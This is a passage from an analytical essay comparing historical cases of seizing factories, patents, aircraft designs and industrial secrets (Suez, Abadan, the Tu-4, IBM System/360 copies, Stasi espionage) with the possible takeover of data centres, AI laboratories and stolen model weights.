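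After 1945 the Soviet Union dismantled factories in its zone of Germany and sent the machines east by train. Brooks accepts that it transferred substantial resources from East Germany, but resources that leave a country do not all become working capacity elsewhere. Well-known accounts from the period describe machines rusting beside railway lines, often without the drawings or workers needed to set them up again. These accounts don't establish what share of the machinery went back into use, so we can't derive a conversion rate from them.

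Soviet policy is better evidence. From 1946 the occupation authorities left many of the remaining factories where they were, turned them into Soviet-owned companies and took their output. They had seen the results of dismantling and evidently expected to get more from a German factory with its German workers than from the same machines in a Soviet factory.

However, running an empire in place became expensive in the long run. A RAND study cited by Brooks estimated that the Soviet empire cost up to 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980, with about two-thirds going to eastern Europe. In 1988 an internal report shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, by estimating the subsidy to the eastern European allies at $17 billion a year.

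Liberman counters that these countries spent more on their own armed forces than they received in subsidies, so Moscow still gained overall. This argument holds only if their armies were useful to Moscow. Brooks doubts that they were, since the Soviet Union had invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia and could hardly rely on their soldiers. Brooks seems right about the later decades. The most profitable years in eastern Germany came immediately after the war, when the Soviet Union was taking existing wealth and did not yet have to support the economy that produced it.

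### Dispersed production and knowledge-based work

Brooks also argues that conquering the most advanced economies now brings much smaller economic gains than it did in the 1940s, even if nobody resists, because production has spread across borders. A country that captured a car industry could once make almost the whole car, but today it might get only a transmission factory, because the engine and body come from other countries. It would then have to build new plants for the missing parts, convert existing ones, or buy the parts abroad.

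The conqueror could try selling the transmissions to their usual customer instead. Brooks expects the customer to buy them for a while and then find another supplier, for fear that the conqueror might seize its goods, fighting might damage the factory, or sanctions might stop the trade. A foreign owner would also stop investing in the factory, so its products would soon be out of date.

Research has spread in a similar way. Brooks cites a count in which new alliances between companies in information technology and biotechnology rose from 6.5 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s. Whoever captures one partner may get only part of a technology, and the foreign partners can leave.

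Brooks's other argument is that knowledge workers are hard to supervise. An inspector can count the coal a miner digs, but can't easily tell whether an engineer staring at a screen is solving a hard problem or avoiding work. The occupier therefore has to watch knowledge workers more closely, which tends to reduce the innovation that makes them valuable. Investors also avoid risky projects in a territory whose ruler might confiscate the profits.

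Liberman's evidence partly answers the argument about supply chains. French industry lost much of its fuel, but Germany still received more than a third of French output in 1941 and 1942. Missing inputs reduced Germany's gains but did not eliminate them. However, Germany had overrun most of western Europe at once, so it controlled many of the suppliers as well as the factories. A modern occupier would probably lack that advantage. A country that occupied only Taiwan would not control the Dutch, Japanese and American companies that chip factories depend on.

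Liberman's evidence applies much less to knowledge work. The economies he studied mostly produced things that an occupier could weigh or count, such as coal, steel, food and munitions. None of the occupiers depended on a conquered laboratory for new ideas. Brooks admits that there is no strong test of his own theory, because nobody has conquered a highly advanced economy since 1945. Liberman therefore has a good case for output that an occupier can measure, and Brooks has one for research.

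Germany's easy victory is another reason not to generalise from France. Brooks suspects that the British, who fought off a German invasion, would also have been much harder to exploit. Liberman himself doesn't expect every conquest to be profitable. In *Russia's Costly Conquest in Ukraine* (2025), he and Kosenko doubt that the occupied regions of south-eastern Ukraine will become economic assets for Russia, since supporting such war-torn territory could cost more than it brings in.

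Brooks adds that advanced states have less reason to conquer one another when their companies can buy what they need. By 1989 a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations were subsidiaries of American firms, so the United States had little to gain from invading. Similarly, Chinese companies that can rent chips in Malaysia have less use for captured ones. Rules against such rentals remove one alternative to seizure.

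### Suez, Abadan and Venezuela

Governments that take over companies on their own territory usually avoid war, but they may still lose the companies' staff, suppliers or customers. Three well-known cases help tell these losses apart.

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through the canal walked out in September, with the old company's encouragement, and many people in Britain and France expected traffic to stop. Egypt kept the canal open with its own pilots, some Greek pilots who had stayed, and recruits from several other countries. The canal did not close until November, when Egypt sank ships in it during the war with Israel, Britain and France, and it reopened the following spring.

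The old Suez Canal Company had overestimated how hard it would be to replace its skilled pilots. Egypt could hire experienced seamen on the open market, and they could learn the route in weeks. The canal also kept its customers, because ships had no other short route between Europe and Asia.

In 1951 Iran nationalised the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company and with it the refinery at Abadan, then the largest in the world. The British technicians had left by October. Iranian staff kept part of the refinery running for the home market, but exports almost stopped. The company threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, and the large Western oil companies, which controlled most of the world's tankers, joined the boycott. A few Italian and Japanese buyers bought cargoes anyway. Large-scale exports resumed only after a coup in 1953 and a new agreement with Western companies in 1954.

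The boycott makes it impossible to tell whether Iran could have run the Abadan refinery without British experts, though people sometimes treat the case as proof that it could not. Iran had far more oil than it could sell, so its engineers never had a reason to run the refinery at full capacity. They might have failed if they had tried, but the lack of buyers would have kept output down either way.

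The Venezuelan state already owned the oil company Petróleos de Venezuela when many of the company's staff joined a strike against President Hugo Chávez that began in December 2002. In early 2003 his government dismissed thousands of them, including many engineers and managers. Oil production collapsed during the strike, then recovered much of the way within months as the remaining employees, retired workers and contractors restarted the wells. By most independent estimates, however, production never returned to its earlier level, and in later years it fell much further.

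Foreign customers, including American refineries, kept buying Venezuelan oil during the first decade of this decline, so an embargo cannot explain those years. The severe American sanctions came much later. Lost skill was not the only cause. The government spent oil revenue on other things when the fields needed investment, and it later took over projects run by foreign companies. The dismissals probably did lasting damage, but nobody can say precisely how much of the decline they caused.

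| Takeover | Staff | Customers | What happened to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal, 1956 | Most foreign pilots left; Egypt replaced them within weeks | Ships kept coming | Little change until the war |
| Abadan refinery, 1951 | British technicians left; Iranian staff stayed | A boycott kept most buyers away | Exports almost stopped for about three years |
| Venezuela's oil company, 2003 | Government dismissed thousands | Continued to buy for years | Partial recovery within months, then a long decline |

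### Data centres and AI companies

Oil is a popular but imperfect comparison for AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares the foreign oil companies that operated in the Middle East in the twentieth century with the technology companies that now sell "sovereign" AI systems to governments. It notes that oil can be produced only where it lies in the ground, whereas the industry presents AI as something every country can grow. A nationalised oilfield still holds its oil if every foreign engineer leaves. When a government nationalises an AI company, it keeps the machines and the current model, but staff who leave can build a competing model in another country.

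A customer boycott would harm a seized data centre much less than it harmed Abadan. Iran needed to sell its oil abroad because it could use only a fraction of it, but a state that seizes a data centre usually wants the computing power for itself. A boycott would matter more if the state hoped to make money by renting out the chips, since foreign customers might avoid them for the same reasons that Brooks's car company would avoid the captured transmission factory.

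Suppliers have more leverage over an occupier that seizes data centres than they had in occupied France. Germany could have eased the French fuel shortage by returning some of the coal and oil it was taking, but an occupier that runs out of parts for Nvidia's chips has few other places to get them. A parts shortage would also take longer to affect operations. French factories needed coal every day, whereas a data centre without the vendor's repairs would still have most of its servers working after a year. A captured chip factory is closer to the French case because it continuously consumes imported gases and chemicals.

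Data centre workers resemble the canal pilots more than the Venezuelan engineers. Their work is skilled but fairly standard, and many other companies employ people who can do it. A government could also leave the company in charge and demand a share of its computing time, much as Germany demanded francs. Computing time is easy to measure, so a small staff could check that the company was delivering it.

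An AI laboratory is more like Venezuela's oil company, in that a mass resignation would do most of its damage later. Supervision would not help much, because officials can tell whether a laboratory has used its chips but can't easily tell whether its researchers chose the best experiments to run.

AI assets also age much faster than anything in these cases. Abadan exported almost nothing for about three years, but the refinery was still valuable afterwards and the oil in the ground had not deteriorated. If a data centre's revenue halves every two years and its owner replaces the chips after four, a site that stands idle for the first three years loses 86 per cent of its lifetime revenue. The resistance in the Ruhr lasted about eight months, from January to September, and the coal was still as useful at the end. American models typically lead Chinese or open-weight ones by six or seven months,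 so a captured model that stayed idle for eight months would probably have no lead left.

This gives the staff of an AI company a stronger position than the Ruhr miners had. The miners had to outlast the occupiers, but the money ran out first. AI engineers would need to refuse to cooperate, or merely work slowly, for only a few months before their model lost most of its advantage. A taker would therefore have good reason to offer them generous terms at the start, because threats that took half a year to work would gain it little more than an outdated model.

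## Historical cases of captured designs and copied machines

Workers who refuse to serve an occupier still can't take back a design that somebody has already copied. States and companies have often tried to catch up by taking information, such as patents, technical reports and software, or a sample machine to pull apart.

### German chemical patents in American hands

Before the First World War, German companies dominated synthetic organic chemistry, the source of most dyes and many drugs. Between 1900 and 1910 they received 70 per cent of all American patents on synthetic organic compounds. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) studied what happened after the United States seized these companies' patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. The government confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents, and between 1919 and 1926 the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of them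 to 326 American firms at below the market price.

A patent is supposed to explain an invention well enough for others to use it, but many of the confiscated German patents did not. BASF described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures of the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, but said little about the catalyst. American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make cinchophen, a gout drug, from a confiscated patent and failed. Du Pont also had trouble making indigo dye, and its first batches came out green.

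The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's production machinery and patents but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The former German supervisors were in jail or had been deported, and nobody else knew how to run the plant.

To measure the longer-term effect, Moser and Voena sorted 128,953 patents granted between 1875 and 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields. Of these, 336 contained at least one licensed German patent. For each field and year, they estimated

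American patents = β × licensed × after 1918 + γ × foreign patents + field + year + error

"Licensed" is 1 for the 336 fields and 0 for the others, and "after 1918" is 1 for the later years. The field term controls for permanent differences between fields, and the year term controls for changes that affected all of chemistry, such as tariffs. β measures how much more American patenting rose in the licensed fields than elsewhere.

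The estimate of β is 0.151 extra patents per field per year, about 24 per cent of the average of 0.619. The paper's abstract gives a rounder 20 per cent. Across 336 fields and 21 years, this is roughly 1,070 additional patents, or about one and a half per licence. The true number is probably smaller, because a patent that belongs to several fields is counted more than once.

The effect first became statistically significant in 1927 and reached its full size only after 1931. The patent office usually took two or three years to grant an application, so the largest increase in inventive work began around 1928 or 1929, six to nine years after the Chemical Foundation issued most of the licences.

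Moser and Voena's checks make it less likely that American firms had chosen licences in fields that were about to grow anyway. American patenting in the two groups of fields had followed similar trends before the war, and French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no comparable increase in the same fields. At Du Pont, the company's own licences had about four times the effect of other firms' licences, which suggests that much of the benefit came from practice in making the product. But the study counts new inventions, and a firm could use a German process profitably for years without patenting anything, so the first useful production probably came sooner than the patents.

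German patenting recovered after the seizure. In the licensed fields, German inventors received 103 American patents in 1911, 2 in 1919 and 103 in 1930, but their share fell from 67 to 37 per cent over the period because other inventors were patenting much more. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) associates the licensing with 28 per cent more invention in Germany, perhaps because German firms now faced competitors.

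### German industrial files after 1945

After the Second World War the Allies controlled Germany, so they could take unpublished files as well as patents. According to the historian Douglas O'Reagan, American staff screened about 3 billion pages from factories and research institutes and selected tens of millions to turn into reports for sale. The material covered subjects from jet engines to butter-making machinery. In October 1945 the president of the American Chemical Society called other people's research results "priceless" and was confident that written reports could convey them.

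British officials started with the same confidence. O'Reagan's *British Postwar Scientific Exploitation, Intellectual Property Law, and Tacit Knowledge* describes how they sent teams of industry investigators in military uniform to German plants. The officials put competitors on the same team so that each firm would make sure the others left nothing out of the report, and they sent copies of the reports to public libraries in industrial cities.

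Within months, firms complained that reports were not enough. The textile company Courtaulds had already sent a team to IG Farben's plant at Dormagen, but said that only the technicians there could supply what it needed to build its own factory. A chemical trade association warned that the programme would produce "a row of reports on the shelf". By October 1946 the Board of Trade, the ministry in charge, agreed that a firm without much research capacity could not set up a German process from a report.

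The firms had a selfish reason to say this, because anyone could read a report, whereas a firm that sent its own engineers to a German plant would keep what they learned to itself. But the Ministry of Fuel and Power, which had no such interest, came to the same view. The reports were not unusually bad, either. The head of the American programme envied them, and the Soviet Union bought every one, at an estimated cost of more than $400,000 a year.

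From July 1946, British policy shifted towards longer visits with less paperwork. This forced officials, who had meant to help whole industries, to favour particular firms. France had doubted from the start that knowledge could be transferred out of its original setting, and it placed students in German laboratories and factories. The Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine (2021) summarises O'Reagan's conclusion that the French approach was fruitful while the American and British reports were relatively ineffective.

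This is good evidence of what officials and industrialists believed, and it fits what Collins later heard from laser builders. It doesn't measure how much any country's production rose, so it can't show how much worse the reports were than the visits. The Allies also recruited German experts. The American rocket programme got Wernher von Braun and many of his colleagues as well as their documents, so it avoided much of the problem of working from documents alone.

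### The Soviet copy of the B-29

A complete machine contains details that its designers never thought to write down. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. The United States had declined to supply the B-29, and Andrei Tupolev's design bureau was struggling to develop a comparable bomber. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Tupolev to copy the American one instead.

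Soviet engineers took one Boeing B-29 apart, kept another as a reference and flew the third. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, about 23 months after the order to build it and nearly five years after the B-29's first flight in September 1942.

Much of the work went into materials. American mills rolled aluminium sheet in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills used millimetres. Replacing a sheet one-sixteenth of an inch (1.59 mm) thick with a 1.5 mm sheet makes the part about 6 per cent thinner and possibly too weak, while a 2 mm sheet makes it 26 per cent heavier. Rounding every part up would have greatly reduced the bomber's range. Tupolev's staff had to recalculate the strength of parts one by one and get the mills to produce new thicknesses. The finished aircraft weighed only about 1 per cent more than the original.

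The Tu-4 was not an exact copy. It had Soviet cannon in place of American machine guns, and Soviet engines from a design bureau that had built American Wright engines under licence in the 1930s. Without that experience, the engines alone might have delayed the project by years. About 900 factories and research institutes took part, according to a count repeated in many histories. Even if the true figure was half that, only a large industrial state with a government willing to override other priorities could have completed the project.

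The Soviet Union built about 850 Tu-4s, which were copies of the American B-29. In October 1951 one of them dropped the first Soviet atomic bomb released from an aircraft. That same month, Soviet-built MiG-15 jets shot down so many B-29s over Korea that the US Air Force stopped sending them on daylight raids. The Tu-4 gave the Soviet Union a way to deliver an atomic bomb, which required only an adequate aircraft, but it was becoming obsolete soon after it entered service. The longer-lasting benefit was that Soviet factories had learned to make new alloys, instruments and control systems, and Tupolev used that knowledge in later bombers.

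### IBM's System/360 in the Soviet bloc

Copying a computer had an added benefit, because the copy could run software that others had already written. IBM announced System/360 in 1964 as a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build the Unified System, a family compatible with System/360, in place of their own incompatible designs.

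The main attraction of IBM's System/360 design was its software. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of the family's largest operating system, later estimated that it took about 5,000 person-years. A Soviet-bloc machine that obeyed the same instructions could run an adapted version of it, along with many programs written by IBM's customers. IBM supplied most of its software free with its machines until 1969, so copies were not very hard to obtain.

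Building the machines was much slower. Engineers in the Soviet bloc mostly designed their own circuits to run IBM's machine instructions, because their factories could not make IBM's components. The first Unified System computers reached customers in about 1972, eight years after IBM announced System/360. IBM had already announced its successor, System/370, in 1970. The Soviet bloc's equivalents of System/370 arrived in the late 1970s, again seven or eight years behind. By this rough measure, copying kept the gap from growing but did not narrow it.

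East Germany was among the quickest to copy foreign machines. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) cites the historian Kristie Macrakis, who found that East German experts had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360, by 1970. By 1973 the state company Robotron was producing 80 to 100 computers a year. That was enough for ministries and large factories, but IBM had sold thousands of System/360 machines in the 1960s.

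Some Soviet computer scientists opposed the decision to follow IBM and wanted to continue with domestic designs such as the BESM-6, a capable machine of the late 1960s. Nobody can know whether those designs would have done better. They would have lacked IBM's library of programs, but their designers would not have had to wait for IBM to announce a computer before starting on their own next one.

### The East German espionage records

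Most spy agencies leave no usable record of what they stole. East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, kept an electronic index, and the scientific part survived the end of the state. It lists 189,725 items that informants in the West supplied between 1968 and 1989, along with their dates, sources and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the index to test whether stolen information raised productivity.

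They measured productivity in 16 industrial sectors in both East and West Germany as the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They then compared the information a sector received over three years with the change in the sector's productivity gap between the two countries over the next three. They controlled for patents, the size of the initial gap, lasting differences between sectors and events that affected every sector in a given year.

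An additional 1.4 items of stolen information per million euros of output, a typical difference between observations, was associated with a reduction of about 7 per cent in the productivity gap with West Germany over three years. The Stasi might have directed its informants to sectors that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only the variation from informants already working in 1970, or from informants who stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects. The stolen information had no clear relation to changes in other Western countries' productivity relative to West Germany's, as one would expect if only East Germany used it.

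*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without the espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower by the end of the Cold War. An earlier working paper version, from 2017, puts East German productivity at about 35 per cent of the West German level in 1989. Reducing that by 13.3 per cent gives about 30 per cent, so twenty years of very successful spying seem to have raised East German productivity by about 5 percentage points relative to the West German level.

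The 2017 version put the effect at less than half as much. Its figure of 6.3 "percentage points" is actually a percentage change in the West-to-East ratio, and corresponds to an East-to-West ratio about 6 per cent lower. The gap between the two estimates is a reason for some caution, though both versions find a real but modest gain.

Most of the benefit apparently came from a small part of the material. The Stasi began grading items in 1980 and rated only 2.8 per cent of the graded items "very valuable". These had by far the largest estimated effect, while Glitz and Meyersson found no detectable effect for the much larger groups rated "average" and "valuable". Items of low value also appeared to help, which does not fully fit this pattern.

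Information helped most where East German productivity was already close to the West's. The estimated effect of each item was about 12 times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap as in the quarter with the largest, where it was indistinguishable from zero. Engineers in the stronger sectors presumably could understand the information and had the equipment to use it.

Espionage did not stop East Germany's weak electronics sector from falling further behind West Germany's. About two-thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to a sector concerned computers and electronics, but productivity in that sector still fell from 21 per cent of the West German level in 1972 to 19 per cent in 1989. The 2017 estimates imply that it would have fallen to 15 per cent without the stolen information.

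In November 1986, the head of the East German optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples to help it make a 1-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered the main items between May and September 1988. East Germany presented its first sample chips that September, about two years after Japanese companies began mass production, but never made them in large numbers. Mass production requires clean rooms and precise machines, which a stolen chip does not provide. According to OODA Loop, Macrakis thinks East German espionage "hit a wall" with advanced chips.

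Espionage also displaced domestic research. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the 2017 simulation, without espionage, East German researchers would have invented more themselves, which would have made up about a quarter of the lost productivity. In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson said that espionage is "not a strategy to become a world leader".

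Macrakis calls the espionage programme a failure and Glitz and Meyersson call it a success because they apply different tests. East Germany failed in its aim of becoming a leader in computing, but it gained a lot for what it spent on spying. Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 paper values the gain at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Marks in 1988, while the intelligence service's yearly operating budget was 13.5 million Deutsche Marks plus 17.5 million East German marks. This comparison leaves out what the factories spent on turning documents into products, which could have been far more than the spying cost.

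### Gilli and Gilli on modern weapons

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying weapons has become much harder since the nineteenth century. Modern weapons contain many more components, which interact in ways that designers discover only by building and testing. As a result, more of the necessary knowledge is held within large organisations and is not written down. An imitator also needs a more advanced industry of its own before it can use a stolen design.

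Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made its predecessors obsolete, in December 1906. Germany commissioned its first comparable ship less than three years later because it already had the shipyards, steelworks and gunmakers. China took longer to answer the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. Its J-20 followed in 2017, although China had advantages that Imperial Germany lacked, including cyber espionage. In 2016 a Chinese businessman pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring to steal data on military aircraft, including the F-22. The early J-20s still flew with Russian engines because Chinese ones were not good enough.

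Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh published replies later in 2019. One difficulty for the argument is that a state can counter a weapon without copying it. If long-range missiles can destroy the airfields that F-22s fly from, China may not need an equal fighter. Another is that a battleship and a stealth fighter differ in much more than complexity, and two cases aren't enough to separate its effect from those of the other differences. China's aircraft industry has also improved a great deal since, and it has built hundreds of J-20s, so the gap looks more like a delay of a decade than a permanent barrier.

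The general point is still persuasive for machines. The Tu-4 took two years when a bomber was mostly metal, engines and guns, and a modern engine blade depends on casting methods that nobody can work out from the finished part. The argument is weaker for software, which Gilli and Gilli treat as one of the main sources of complexity. Millions of lines of code are hard to write, but a thief who gets all the code has a perfect copy, provided the hardware it controls is also available.

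### Weights compared with patents and sample machines

| Case | What the taker got | What it lacked | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German chemical patents, from 1919 | Licences for 727 patents | Catalyst details, German staff | First clear effect in 1927, largest after 1931 | About 24% more American patents in the licensed fields |
| German industrial files, from 1945 | Tens of millions of pages | Practice alongside German technicians | Not measured | Reports were rarely enough to set up a process |
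| Tu-4, from 1945 | Three working B-29s | Drawings, American materials and parts | 23 months to first flight | About 850 bombers, soon outdated |
| IBM System/360 copies | Instruction set, software, sample machines | Comparable chips and components | About eight years behind IBM | A large software library and a gap that did not close |
| East German espionage, 1968–89 | 189,725 items | Advanced factories, above all in electronics | Gains measured over three-year periods | Productivity ratio 13.3% higher than without it (as a share of the actual ratio), fewer patents |
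| J-20 fighter | Some stolen American data | Engines, experience of integrating systems | About 12 years after the F-22 | A working fighter, at first with Russian engines |

If the lead is only six or seven months, a stolen model that took as long to use as any of these designs would be worthless by the time it could be used. The delays were long mainly because the taker had to manufacture something. A factory may be unable to make what a patent or blueprint describes, whereas model weights are already the finished product.

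The three captured B-29s are a better comparison for stolen model weights than the Tu-4 is. Soviet pilots could fly them long before any Soviet factory could build one. But there were only three, and a fourth would have required the whole industrial programme. Someone who steals a model's weights can make more copies without such a programme, and without having to choose between metal sheet that is too thin and sheet that is too heavy, as the engineers copying the B-29 did.

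IBM's software is an even closer parallel. Once the Soviet bloc had compatible computers, it could use thousands of person-years of American work without repeating it. Nearly all of the eight-year delay came from the hardware. A taker with suitable AI chips is already past that stage. A taker without them is roughly where the Soviet bloc was in 1968, with access to excellent software but no good machine to run it on, though today's taker may be able to rent or smuggle one.

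Weights are more like a patent when whoever takes them wants to build the next model. They contain the result of training but not the reasons for the developer's choices, much as BASF's patent described the apparatus but not the catalyst. To copy the B-29, Soviet industry had to learn how to make every part, and it came out of the project able to design better bombers. Copying a file of weights takes no such effort, and the thief learns almost nothing about training by doing it.

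East Germany's experience suggests that stolen models would most help laboratories that are already strong. This is probably true for building on a model and much less true for running one. A more serious warning is that theft can displace domestic research. A government that could steal a better model every year might stop funding the expensive training runs from which its own engineers learn. East German companies lost their secret supply of Western technology when the Stasi collapsed, and a laboratory that relied on theft could lose its supply as soon as the developer improved security.
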